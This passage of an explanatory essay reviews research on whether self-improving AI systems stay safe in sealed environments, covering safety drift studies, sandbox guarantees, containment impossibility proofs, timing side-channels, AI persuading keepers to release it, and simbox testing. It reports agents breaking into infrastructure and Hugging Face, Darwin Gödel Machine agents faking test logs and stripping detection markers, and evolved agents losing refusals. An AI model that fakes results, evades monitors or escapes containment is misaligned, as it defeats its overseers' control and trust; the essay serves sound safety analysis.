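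OpenAI came close to running such an experiment by accident. After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, it shut down a service used for training and restored it with much tighter restrictions. In August it confined work on its Astra model to more secure environments. The computing power allocated to Astra fell by 59% in the following week, but researchers moved most of it to other models, offsetting about 85% of the loss. OpenAI published where the computing power went but not how much the research slowed in the more restricted environments, which would have been better evidence of how much a laboratory depends on its connections.

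In a survey of OpenAI's research staff, the median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its computing power to keep their coding agents for three months. This hints that computing power is harder to replace than staff, which fits the view that computing power matters most. But the trade was hypothetical, and the remaining staff would still have chosen which problems to work on.

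Faster progress would not settle the matter either, because in Burtsev's model more computing power or staff can speed up research without changing whether gains compound. Even when gains compound, the delay between an improvement and its return in a successor limits the pace. With a ratio of 1.2 and a delay of six months, a gain takes at least 1.9 years to double, however much research the laboratory does. An observer would therefore have to follow several generations of models and measure how much each one added to the productivity of the next, with computing power and staff held constant.

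The most direct test would repeat the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues with two groups of agents. Both would get the same model, computers and stored library, but only one would have the live web and advice from people. If the two groups did equally well, the outside connection would be convenient but not necessary for that kind of research. If the sealed group fell behind only on questions that depended on recent results, it would need occasional updates. If the gap widened month after month on every kind of question, that would support Hanson and Hall.

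## Whether safe behaviour lasts in a closed loop

The builders of a sealed system that kept improving would want it to behave as well after many rounds of improvement as it did on the first day. In the Moltbook paper, from February 2026, Wang and colleagues argue that a society of AI agents cannot combine continuous self-evolution, complete isolation and unchanging safety.

### From unseen cases to decay

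The argument starts from a reference distribution, π*, which gives every possible text the probability it would have if the agents' output matched human values perfectly. Nobody can write π* down, but the theory uses it as a fixed standard. If *P*ₜ is the distribution that the agents learn from in round *t*, the divergence *D*(π* ‖ *P*ₜ) measures how far they have departed from safety. It grows when they rarely produce texts that π* favours.

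Let Θₜ stand for the weights of all the agents in round *t*. The system is isolated if

*P*(Θₜ₊₁ | Θₜ, π*) = *P*(Θₜ₊₁ | Θₜ).

Human values can influence the agents only through what the builders put in at the start, so by the data-processing inequality, the agents' information about those values can never increase.

In each round, the agents write *N* texts and retrain on those alone. If a safe behaviour, such as refusing one unusual kind of request, appears in a share *p* of the texts they produce, the chance that none of the *N* texts contains it is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With 10,000 texts per round, a behaviour that appears in one text in 1,000 is missing from about one round in 22,000, while one that appears in one text in 10,000 is missing from 37% of rounds.

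Training on a sample without the behaviour does nothing directly to preserve it. Wang and colleagues then assume that it decays. If the sample contains nothing similar either, they assume that the behaviour's expected share in the next round is at most

(1 − η) × *p* + *r*,

where η is a fixed number between 0 and 1 and *r* is a remainder. With η at 10% and no remainder, the behaviour loses at least a tenth of its share on average. As it gets rarer it goes missing more often, so the losses accumulate.

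### Gaps in the proof

The inequality shows that information about human values cannot grow, but it allows that information to stay constant. A system could keep an untouched copy of its original safety rules beside the parts that change, and the copy would hold the same information forever. Such a system would still be isolated by the paper's definition, because the copy is part of its current state. Another problem is that the paper treats π* as one fixed distribution, so both sides of the inequality are zero, as they are for theorems, unless human values are modelled as uncertain.

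All the decay therefore comes from the added assumption. That assumption is plausible for some behaviours, but experiments are needed to show whether a network forgets how to refuse while it practises something else.

Even if the assumption is right, it doesn't show that the agents become harmful. It applies to any rare behaviour, including harmful outputs in a well-behaved system, so those should fade too. In the bag of balls, if 95% of the balls are safe and chance alone decides, a safe colour has a 95% chance of taking over the whole bag. Wang and colleagues allow for this outcome, which they call collapse within the safe set, but they count it as a loss of safety because the divergence from π* still rises. By that measure, a chatbot that came to answer every question with the same polite refusal would be much less safe, although it would be useless and few people would call it dangerous.

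The paper's title describes safety as "always vanishing", but its corollary concludes only that isolated self-evolution "typically" reduces safety, and only if training has already made parts of the safe set very improbable. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) treats the result as "a design constraint rather than a universal empirical law", which is about as much as the proof supports.

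### Twenty rounds with Qwen3-8B

Wang and colleagues also tested agents built on Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. Some agents evolved by reinforcement learning, with a questioner setting problems for a solver. Others evolved through memory, by discussing topics with one another and storing summaries. Over 20 rounds, the researchers measured how the agents responded to 50 harmful requests, using an attack that automatically searches for extra text to make a model comply. They rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). They also used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether a model picks true answers.

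Under reinforcement learning, the harmfulness score rose from 3.6 to 4.1 and the TruthfulQA score fell. The memory agents' harmfulness rose more slowly, but their truthfulness fell more steeply, perhaps because they summarised and passed on one another's mistakes.

The attack already worked well before the agents had evolved, with a starting score of 3.6. The larger problem is that Wang and colleagues describe no control group. To show that isolation caused the decline, they would need to put the same agents through the same 20 rounds with some outside correction. Without that comparison, the decline could come from any further training of a small model.

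It is also unclear how isolated the agents were. The reinforcement-learning agents followed *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026), in which the questioner and the solver both search a copy of English Wikipedia. The memory agents followed *EvolveR* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), in which the agent can query an outside knowledge base and earns rewards for matching reference answers. Wang and colleagues don't specify whether they kept these parts. If they did, the agents became less safe despite a steady supply of human-written facts, which would suggest that isolation was not the cause.

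The experiment also doesn't show that the agents kept improving. In Yue and colleagues' tests, the larger of two models averaged 0.366 after the first round, 0.372 after the second and 0.360 after the third, and further rounds added little or nothing. Over its twenty rounds, the experiment may mostly have measured agents that had stopped improving but were still getting worse at refusing.

### Who was talking on Moltbook

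The paper's other evidence comes from Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, which opened in January 2026. Wang and colleagues call it a representative closed system and describe agents there that adopted an invented religion, cheered a call for machines to break free of human control, and added detail to a plan for destroying civilisation. The theory describes agents retraining on one another's posts, but none of these cases involves such retraining.

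People were also heavily involved. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used posting times to estimate how many agents people were prompting. The agents' software normally wakes them on a schedule, every four hours or more, whereas a person can prompt an agent at any time. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts in two weeks, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, 54.8% posted so irregularly that a person was probably prompting them, and the rest were unclear. Li checked the method using a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent needed someone to log it in again. Irregular posters made up 87.7% of the agents that returned in the first six hours.

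Li traced the religion, Crustafarianism, to an account that posted at irregular intervals. The call for machines to break free came from WinWard, one of four accounts that together wrote 32% of the comments Li analysed, nearly all on a single day. The four often commented on the same post within seconds of one another, which suggests a bot farm. Even agents that post on schedule follow files in which their owners set the agents' beliefs, personality and posting rules, according to *When Agents Talk* (2026). We can therefore learn little from Moltbook about what agents do when nobody corrects them.

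Human involvement doesn't guarantee variety. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) followed 30,076 regularly active agents on the site until June. Over the weeks, each agent's output became less varied and the agents came to resemble one another slightly more, although people were configuring and steering them throughout.

### Drift without isolation

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that self-improving systems can lose safe behaviour. The researchers compared systems before and after changes to their weights, memory or workflow (the steps a system follows to produce an answer), and also tried simple fixes. The first row of the table uses figures from *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026), which cites the same agent.

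| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After a simple fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a computer-use agent | Unsafe actions completed | 39.5% | 55.3% | – |
| Memory of a coding agent | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow of a coding system | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The coding agent in the second row had solved only ordinary software problems and saved the strategies that worked. The fix was to instruct it to treat its memories as references, not rules. In the third row, the evolved workflow wrote three answers and combined them, tending to favour the most detailed one. When the request was to write malicious software, the most detailed answer was also the most harmful. Instructing the workflow to pay attention to safety helped a little.

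Safety declined gradually in some cases and suddenly in others. Shao and colleagues retrained two models with Absolute Zero, the system in which a model sets itself programming problems, and the models' safety fell steadily over 200 training steps. A simulated customer-service agent seemed stable for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It learned to associate refunds with high ratings, and its safety had collapsed by round 60.

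Absolute Zero uses the Python interpreter as its evaluator, which is reliable but cannot detect whether an answer is harmful. A system can therefore have feedback that corrects it for one purpose and none for another. A sealed theorem prover with a perfect proof checker would also lack feedback on harmful replies if it had to talk to people.

None of these agents needed to be isolated to drift. Most worked on tasks that people had written.

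### When success and safety pull apart

A formula from Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, suggests why this happens. Suppose a model can answer in several ways. Let *s* be how safe each way is, and let *w* be the factor by which training raises its weight because it succeeds. Then

change in average safety = Cov(*s*, *w*) / E[*w*].

The covariance in the numerator measures whether safer answers also tend to succeed more. If success and safety are unrelated, it is zero and training leaves safety unchanged. If less safe answers succeed more often, it is negative and training reduces safety.

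A model might answer carefully 90% of the time and recklessly 10% of the time. If reckless answers finish more tasks and training gives them twice the weight, their share rises to 18% after one round, 47% after three and 78% after five. This would happen with or without a seal, because the evaluator rewards success regardless of how the system achieved it.

Cho and colleagues tested reinforcement learning in which the reward depends on a checkable answer to a mathematics or coding problem. Reinforcement learning lowered the rate of harmful answers on five sets of harmful prompts by about 3 percentage points on average compared with the starting models, while supervised training, in which a model learns to copy example solutions, raised it by about 25. The tasks came from outside, so this was not a closed loop, but the result counts against the idea that every kind of further training makes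 a model less safe.

Results varied between models, though. On the largest prompt set, a mathematics model that initially gave harmful answers 63% of the time improved a great deal, but the 32-billion-weight model, already trained to follow instructions, went from 9.9% harmful answers to 15.7%. The second result is more relevant to a builder who seals in a well-behaved model. It is also closer to what Shao and colleagues found with Absolute Zero, which uses checkable rewards too.

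### Comparisons with agents that did not evolve

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) ran the kind of controlled comparison that Wang and colleagues left out, although it tested self-evolution rather than isolation. It paired each personal-assistant agent that could revise its instructions, memory or tools with an otherwise identical agent that could not. Both worked with a fictional person's emails, calendar, and medical and financial records. The evolving agents received feedback on whether they had completed a task, but not on whether they had done it safely.

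The evolving agents completed 47.2% of the final tasks, and the non-evolving agents completed 35.7%. The evolving agents also broke safety rules in 316 of 720 final tests, while the non-evolving agents broke none. This difference is partly due to the design, because the researchers searched for tests that the non-evolving agents passed. A fairer comparison counts every version of a test they tried. The evolving agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), and the non-evolving agents failed 833 (24%). Even this gap probably overstates the effect in ordinary use, since the researchers were looking for cases where evolution did harm. In one typical failure, an agent wrote a tool that removed private details only if the user asked for it.

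*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also reports that agents became less safe after learning from harmless tasks, even though their underlying model stayed the same. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods. All 21 saved unsafe procedures as reusable skills, and 15 repeated the harm in a new session. The practice tasks included malicious requests, so the study measures how well agents retain unsafe lessons rather than how often they develop them on their own.

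Together these studies give good evidence that safety drift is a risk for self-improving agents, but they don't show that it is inevitable or that sealing the environment makes it worse. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* lists as an open question whether a loop can preserve a safety property without human input.

### Faked test results

An agent can also undermine the evidence people use to judge it. The developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine found that some of its agents claimed to have used tools they had not used. An agent would write a fake log showing that it had run software tests and they had passed, and later rely on it as if it were real.

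The developers then asked the system to reduce this behaviour, using a scoring program that looked for markers left by genuine tool use. In some cases the agent removed the markers that the program used to detect fakes, despite instructions not to, and scored well without solving the problem. The developers caught this because the system recorded every change.

This evaluator was weak because it read evidence that the agent could write or alter. Gong and colleagues distinguish evaluators whose standards drift from fixed evaluators with a blind spot, and here a fixed evaluator's blind spot was enough to cause the failure. A program that ran the tests itself, where the agent couldn't interfere, would have been much harder to fool. Sealing the environment would not have helped, just as it would not have helped with GenProg's deleted answer file.

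### Verifiers, resets and outside data

Wang and colleagues propose several remedies but test none of them. The first is an outside verifier that removes unsafe material before the agents learn from it. It could be a set of fixed rules or a person who reviews samples.

Before sealing the system, its builders could install fixed rules that the agents cannot change, and the system would still be isolated by the paper's definition. Unlike fixed rules, human reviewers can sometimes recognise dangers that nobody foresaw, but involving them would end the isolation.

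An imperfect verifier can still make reckless answers rarer. Das and colleagues built a monitor that read one model's written reasoning and stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs (71%), while wrongly flagging 11 of 113 safe ones. If a verifier caught the same share of reckless answers in the example above, their weight would fall from 2 to about 0.6, and they would become rarer with each round. This works only if the verifier misses answers at random. If it always misses the same kind, that kind still doubles its weight while the others disappear, so training selects for the answers the verifier misses. The monitor had such a weakness. It caught about 90% of the harm that came from altered instructions or memories, but only 55% of the harm from tools, where the flaw could be in the tool's code while the reasoning looked harmless. Mao and colleagues propose checking each skill both when the agent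 saves it and when a later task retrieves it, which would at least give the verifier a second chance in a new context.

The second remedy is to compare the agents periodically with a safe starting version and reset them if they have moved too far from it. This could also run inside a sealed environment, with the starting version in locked storage. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring the agents' distance from human values, but they say nobody can write those values down as a distribution, so in practice the comparison would be with the original model or a fixed set of tests.

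*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that every generation can pass its own safety check while the system crosses a safety boundary over the long run. If each version may be 1% less safe than the one before, 20 versions can lose 18% of the original safety without failing a check. Comparing each version with the original prevents this. The timing of checks is also difficult. The customer-service agent would have passed a check at round 50, and a check at round 60 would have come too late for the customers in between. Resets also remove skills along with faults. Wang and colleagues would keep the knowledge that proves safe and useful, but separating it from the rest is most of the original problem.

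Another proposal, to make agents forget old memories or shrink their weights slightly, has a similar drawback because it could erase their safety training, which is among the oldest things they learned.

The third remedy is to add a small amount of real-world data in each round. In the simple model, a steady correction of 1% removes nearly all the error. But the data has to contain what the agents are losing. Encyclopedia articles might slow the fall in truthfulness but do nothing for refusals, which need examples of refusing. Lai and colleagues found that owners of varied agents on Moltbook supplied distinctive material from their own interests and changed it when the agents became repetitive. Simply intervening more often did not distinguish them from other owners. This evidence is only suggestive, since it comes from 11 interviews and a survey of 53 owners.

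Safety examples may also work less well when added afterwards than as a regular part of training. Shao and colleagues gave one Absolute Zero model extra safety training after it had evolved, and its rate of safe answers rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate.

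## What a sandbox can guarantee for a system that changes itself

A system's behaviour can become less safe as the system changes, so its builders will want protection that doesn't depend on how it behaves. A sandbox can provide some. A barrier enforced from outside a program limits the program however it changes, provided that the program can't alter the barrier and that every channel to the outside passes through it.

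### Why a barrier can outlast the program behind it

To save a file or send a message, an ordinary program has to make a request to the operating system, which checks it against a list of permissions and either carries it out or rejects it. The decision depends only on the request and the list, not on the program's intelligence. If a program may write to only one folder, its thousandth version may write cleverer things there, but it still can't write anywhere else. Nobody needs to understand the thousandth version to know this. By contrast, a model's learned tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights that self-improvement may change.

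A barrier can also limit self-improvement. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, points out that an AI confined to a box couldn't upgrade its hardware and would have trouble reading the whole internet or running copies of itself. Keeping its code in read-only memory would also make the code difficult to rewrite. The AI could still learn and work out better rules for its own thinking. Turchin guesses that this might make it 10 to 1,000 times more intelligent and allow it to escape, but no measurement supports those figures.

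Greater intelligence helps a program escape only if the barrier has a flaw. Most barriers are software, and software has bugs. Each improvement makes the program more likely to find one, so an early version's failure to escape is poor evidence that later versions will fail too. Engineers can reduce the number of flaws. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge, 2021) mentions work that guaranteed the correct implementation of an operating system. Such a guarantee covers only the properties that the engineers stated, and it normally assumes that the chips work as designed.

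Channels are also easy to overlook. Suppose a program may give only one yes-or-no answer but can choose which minute of the hour to give it in. It then has 2 × 60 = 120 possible messages, so it can send almost seven bits instead of one. Designers who notice this channel can close it by releasing every answer on the hour.

Isolation has failed in practice. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

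Even a flawless sandbox controls only which actions a program can take. It doesn't prevent harmful uses of the actions it permits. A program allowed to send email can send a fraudulent message as easily as an honest one.

### No algorithm can recognise every harmful program

A more useful barrier would stop everything harmful and let everything else through. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no algorithm can do this for every program. The paper calls a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting on the outside world when there is reason to predict harm to people, and lets it act otherwise.

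Their proof builds on the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be unsolvable in 1936. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a given program would eventually stop on a given input. A programmer could then write a contrary program that takes the code of any program, uses the checker to predict whether that program would stop when given its own code as input, and then does the opposite. When the contrary program is given its own code, it runs forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever. The checker is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

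Suppose a harm checker could always tell whether running a program would harm people. For any program *T* and any input *I*, we can write a new program with two steps.

1. Run *T* on *I*.
2. Do something that harms people.

The first step harms nobody because it is pure calculation, so the new program does harm exactly when *T* stops on *I*. Checking the new program for harm would therefore show whether *T* stops, which would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so the harm checker can't exist.

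For example, *T* might test whole numbers one by one for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture and stop if it finds one. To judge whether the two-step program is dangerous, the harm checker would then have to settle the conjecture. A checker that worked for every possible *T* would have to settle every conjecture of this kind.

Harm is one example of a more general limit, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. His theorem covers properties of what programs do, as opposed to how long their code is or which instructions it contains. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property. Alfonseca and colleagues list some simple cases, such as whether a program accepts exactly one password and whether two programs stop on exactly the same inputs. The second case matters for a system that changes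 itself, because a builder might want a tool that compares each new version with the old one and confirms that nothing important has changed. No tool can determine, for every pair of programs, even whether they stop on the same inputs.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply their result to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine could run any program on any input, and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. They expect it to be harder to judge than "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. The record holder with five internal states, whose entire code is a table of ten entries, stops after 47,176,870 steps. The best six-state program known when they wrote their paper runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps.

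### What the proof leaves possible

The paper's title is much stronger than its theorem. The proof itself depends on isolation, since the first step of the program it constructs is harmless only because "a Turing machine is isolated from the external world". (A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory.) A barrier that blocks all output therefore prevents harm through that output without judging any program. It does not "contain" the machine in the paper's sense, because it also blocks harmless actions.

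Capping the run time also avoids the theorem. If an outside timer stops every program after a million steps, the builders only need to know whether the program does harm within a million steps. They can find out by running a copy in isolation for that long and looking at the actions it tries to take, provided they can recognise a harmful action. But the program's behaviour may depend on its input, and a program that reads 100 binary digits has about 10³⁰ possible inputs. If it reads news reports or talks to people, the builders would also have to predict what it will read and hear. The cap therefore makes the question answerable in principle, but working out the answer may take far too long. The same is true of any real computer, because its memory is finite.

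Another option is for the builders to choose a property, such as never writing outside one folder, and accept only programs that come with a proof that they have it. Finding such a proof can be very hard, but checking one takes a predictable time. The checker doesn't have to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe, because it rejects every program without a valid proof. This means rejecting some safe programs, just as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must pass up some good rewrites.

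Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that in practice people will have to accept some error rate, perhaps a tiny one, when they judge whether a machine is harmful. But the proof doesn't determine whether the errors will be rejecting safe machines or accepting harmful ones. A checker that rejects whatever it can't verify errs only by being too strict, at least for properties that somebody has stated precisely, and nobody has yet done that for "does not harm people".

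CSER objects that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers need to know about particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, a program that prints one sentence and stops is entirely predictable. The general busy beaver problem remains unsolvable, but an online collaboration has since settled the five-state case, with a computer-checked proof in 2024 that no five-state program that stops runs for longer than the record holder.

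Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of software, such as programs that schedule trains, but they doubt this will help with a superintelligence, which would be written in a general programming language and take the state of the world as its input. CSER replies that even a very capable AI needn't run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, yet nobody thinks this makes people unpredictable in principle.

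CSER is right about the logic, and it doesn't claim that complex AI systems will be predictable in practice. But its reply is weaker for a system that rewrites itself. The first version is a particular program that engineers can study, but the later versions don't exist yet. If the system can turn itself into any program, the builders again have to judge arbitrary programs. They can avoid this by restricting the rewrites, for example by letting a new version run only if it passes the same proof check as the old one, but then the system improves only as fast as it can find proofs.

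### Every useful answer is a leak

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues that builders would gain little from refusing all output, even if that is the one barrier that needs no judgement. He considers building AI in a virtual world from which nothing can escape, and letting it design its successors there while people watch. He calls this the "leakproof singularity" and concludes that it is "impossible, or at least pointless". The system must affect people somehow to be of any use or interest, and even watching it lets information out.

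Chalmers then argues that a leak of information may be enough for the system to escape. The people who run the virtual world can presumably give it more access, so it may only need to persuade them, for instance by describing the diseases it could cure. Even without a conversation, a system that knew enough about human psychology could behave in ways that made observers want to let it out. People must therefore stop information from getting in as well as out. Some gets in anyway, because the design of the virtual world reveals something about its designers. Chalmers believes that a system far beyond human intelligence will almost certainly get out if it wants to. He is more hopeful about earlier systems, which he thinks are almost certainly safer in a virtual world than in a physical body.

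It is hard to dispute that any useful system must leak some information. Whether a leak leads to an escape is much less certain, because that depends on how much gets out and what people do with it. Alfonseca and colleagues mention experiments by Yudkowsky in which one person played the AI and tried to talk another into releasing it, as well as Yampolskiy's suggestion of restricting a confined AI to yes-or-no answers.

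A system that gives one yes-or-no answer a day produces 365 bits a year, the equivalent of fewer than 50 letters of ordinary text. If it instead writes 5,000 lines of code with 40 characters each, it produces about 1.6 million bits, which would take more than 4,000 years to send at one bit a day.

Running code that a system wrote also differs in kind from asking it a yes-or-no question. Before asking the question, people can decide what they will do after each answer and check that both actions are acceptable. If an engineer asks whether to use steel or concrete for a bridge, and both designs meet the safety code, a malicious answer can only make the bridge more expensive. When people run the system's code, the system has designed the action itself, and nobody has listed the possibilities beforehand.

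The protection weakens as the number of answers grows. Twenty yes-or-no answers can form 1,048,576 different sequences, too many for a committee to examine one by one. Even a single answer can do enormous damage if people haven't prepared for it to be wrong, for example if they ask whether a vaccine is safe and don't run a trial.

Checking the output automatically can greatly reduce how much information leaves the sandbox. A formal proof can run to millions of lines, but a proof checker needs only one bit to report whether it is valid. A sealed prover could keep the proof inside and release only that verdict, so nobody outside would have to read or run anything the prover wrote. But mathematicians wouldn't learn why the theorem is true, which is much of what they want from a proof.

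### Raising AI in a world that hides ours

Jacob Cannell's 2022 post *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (short for *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*) takes up the idea of virtual worlds. A "simbox" is a simulated world in which AI agents grow up, compete and cooperate while people outside study them to find out how capable a design is and how much its agents care about others. Cannell compares this with nuclear weapons testing, which engineers now do in simulations instead of in reality.

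Cannell relies more on the agents' ignorance than on the security of the sandbox. The agents live in low-tech worlds, often with magic in place of technology, and have no concept of computation or simulation. Like Chollet, Cannell thinks that even a genius can do little without the knowledge of a technological civilisation, so he expects a powerful mind raised in this way to pose almost no risk of escape. If an agent's potential benefits are small compared with the risk, its builders would let out at most a few bits of information, such as its test scores.

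Agents that know they are in a simulation would also spoil the experiment, because an agent that thinks it is being judged has a reason to behave well whatever it cares about. Cannell worries that agents who believe in an afterlife that rewards kindness might be kind only for the reward, so the designers would have to give their worlds other beliefs. The human judges' opinions never reach the agents, so the agents can't learn to please the judges. One proposed final test gives a victorious agent a choice between ruling its world forever and dying to bring everyone else back to life.

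*A way to make solving alignment 10.000 times easier* argues for building a sealed environment as a large open-source project, where researchers could test safety methods and fail as often as they liked. *Distinguishing test from training* objects to a related plan to keep a superintelligence unsure whether it is still being tested. It asks readers to imagine being a copied mind that slow, rather dim aliens have put through a series of nested simulations, and to consider how they would recognise the real world when they reached it. Keepers would probably find it hard to fool a much cleverer mind about something that is obvious to the keepers themselves.

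The objection is strong against plans to deceive an AI that already knows about computers and people. Cannell proposes not to build such an agent until the tests are over, which avoids most of the problem but makes the results less informative. Today's leading models learn from the human record, so their builders can't raise the same models in ignorance of it. Cannell accepts that the tests evaluate a design more than an individual agent. After the tests, the builders would use the successful design to train one more agent outside the simbox. The agent that people use would therefore not have been tested there, and it would have read about simulations, deception and power. Cannell hopes that tests at many sizes will show how a design's behaviour changes as it grows, but the effect of changing what it learns from is a separate question.

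Hiding the outside world can also hinder self-improvement. Chalmers notes that the agents' minds could run separately from the simulated physics, as they do in most computer games. Agents who explored their world would never find their own brains, so they couldn't modify them. He suspects they would believe that mind and matter are separate. To study self-improvement, the builders would have to give the agents special access to their own workings, and that access would strongly hint that somebody designed their world.

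### A test covers one version

Cannell's problem of testing one agent and using another arises for every system that changes itself. Yampolskiy points out that a proof of safety applies only to particular code, so each change requires a new proof. He suspects that a slightly modified program is easier to prove safe than a new one. He also worries that small errors could build up over generations and together cause a failure, because bugs that don't affect performance are hard to notice.

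Tests have the same limitation, and they give less certainty. A version that does something dangerous once in 1,000 tasks has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 test tasks without doing it, so it takes about 3,000 clean tests to be 95% sure that the rate is below one in 1,000. For one in a million, it takes about three million. If the system changes, those tests don't strictly apply to the new version. A system that updated itself 100 times a day would need 300,000 tests a day to meet even the one-in-1,000 standard.

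Measuring improvement can be just as slow. Turchin gives the example of a new version of a chess program that wins 5,050 of 10,000 games against the old one. If the games are like coin tosses, luck alone would often produce a lead that size. The new version would have to keep up that winning rate for about 40,000 games for its lead to reach two standard deviations, the usual threshold for taking a result seriously. Turchin expects the number of tests needed to grow exponentially with the system's complexity, and thinks this could cancel out much of the growth from self-improvement.

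These figures assume that the test tasks resemble the real ones and that the system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. The second assumption may be getting harder to check. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) reports that leading models are becoming harder to oversee. An earlier AISI report, introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, drew on 25 expert interviews to map current oversight and how it could degrade.

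Some researchers would prefer a proof that covers all future versions at once. Chalmers describes proposals for AI that provably has benign values and provably passes them on to every system it creates. He considers this an ideal to aim for but doubts that the first such systems will come about that way. An approved value could be lost if, for example, an emergency forced a system to build a powerful successor quickly.

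Yampolskiy also mentions a logical obstacle, Löb's theorem. It implies that a consistent, sufficiently strong mathematical system can't prove that everything it proves is true. A program therefore can't fully justify trusting the proofs of a successor with an equally strong prover. The obstacle is smaller if one fixed checker outside the system examines every version, because the program then doesn't have to justify trusting its successor's reasoning. People still have to trust the checker, though.

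The builders can also control when changes take effect. Turchin notes that a program that overwrites the code it is running may crash, so it will probably edit a copy and then switch to it. The switch is a natural point for an outside check. The barrier can keep the old version running until the new one passes, and store the old one in case the new one fails later. But an agent can also change its behaviour without a restart or any change to its code, by adding notes to its memory. This is how the coding agent became much less likely to refuse harmful requests. For such a system, the check would have to cover its memory too.

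Chalmers similarly proposes slowing development by giving the first systems a strong preference against creating successors, so that people could study each generation before deciding whether to allow another. If each check took a day, there could be at most 365 new versions a year, however quickly the system could write them.

### Openings in the barrier

Much of what a system needs to develop has to come through the barrier. Laboratories take in data, human judgements and experimental results throughout the year, and each requires an opening. How much an opening weakens the barrier depends partly on whether the system has to send something out to receive the input.

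A sealed system can receive some information without sending any out. The builders can install a library before they close the barrier, and they can deliver a file of news and measurements every morning, chosen without consulting the system. Other inputs require the system to send something out. It must describe a new experiment of its own design to get the result, talk to a user to learn what the user wants, show its work to human graders to have it graded, and send a query to search the web. The more freely the system can phrase its requests, the more information it can send.

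Suppose a sealed system is looking for a better battery material. The builders could give it a list of 1,024 mixtures that chemists have already judged safe to make, and let it choose one a day. Each choice sends out ten bits, and the chemists know in advance every request it could make. If the best mixture isn't on the list, the system will never find it. Letting it describe any mixture would remove that limit, but somebody would then have to judge whether each request is safe, and no algorithm can do that reliably for every request that contains a program.

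One-way inputs carry some risk too. Anything the system reads about people could help it persuade them, and anything it reads about computers would ruin the kind of test Cannell proposes. Someone may also plant instructions in outside text to influence the system. These inputs don't let anything out directly, but they can change what the system sends through channels that are already open.

How much isolation the builders give up therefore depends on what the system works on. A theorem prover can keep its evaluator inside the barrier and needs to send out very little. A system that develops drugs has to order experiments, and a system that learns to advise patients has to talk to them. Chalmers suggests removing the barriers in stages as people gain confidence, first allowing limited communication and later giving the systems access to the physical world and to their own code. At each stage,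 the builders remove a limit on what the system can do and rely more on their tests of how it tends to behave.

If the tests turn out badly, Chalmers would leave the systems in isolation. He thinks switching them off might be out of the question if they are conscious, since that would be a form of genocide. But people could slow down the simulation while they worked on other designs.

The table lists the main guarantees, with the conditions that each one needs.

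| Guarantee | Conditions | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| The program never takes a blocked action, whatever it turns into | It can't alter the barrier, and every channel passes through it | Harm through permitted actions |
| At most a fixed number of bits leaves | The system picks from a fixed list of messages, and the builders control the timing | What people do in response |
| The program stops after a fixed time | A timer outside its control can cut it off | Anything it does before then |
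| The program has a stated property, such as never writing outside one folder | The proof checker is sound, the stated property is the intended one, and the program hasn't changed since the proof | Properties that nobody stated |
| Every later version has that property too | A fixed outside checker must approve each version before it runs | Changes that bypass the check, such as new memories |
| Dangerous behaviour is probably rarer than a chosen rate | Enough clean tests, realistic tasks, the same behaviour in tests as in use, and an unchanged system | Later versions and unfamiliar situations |
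| Agents in a simulated world don't behave well merely to impress the people watching | They don't suspect that anyone is judging them | Agents of the same design that learn from human text |
| A filter stops every harmful program and passes every harmless one | None: no algorithm can do this for all programs | – |
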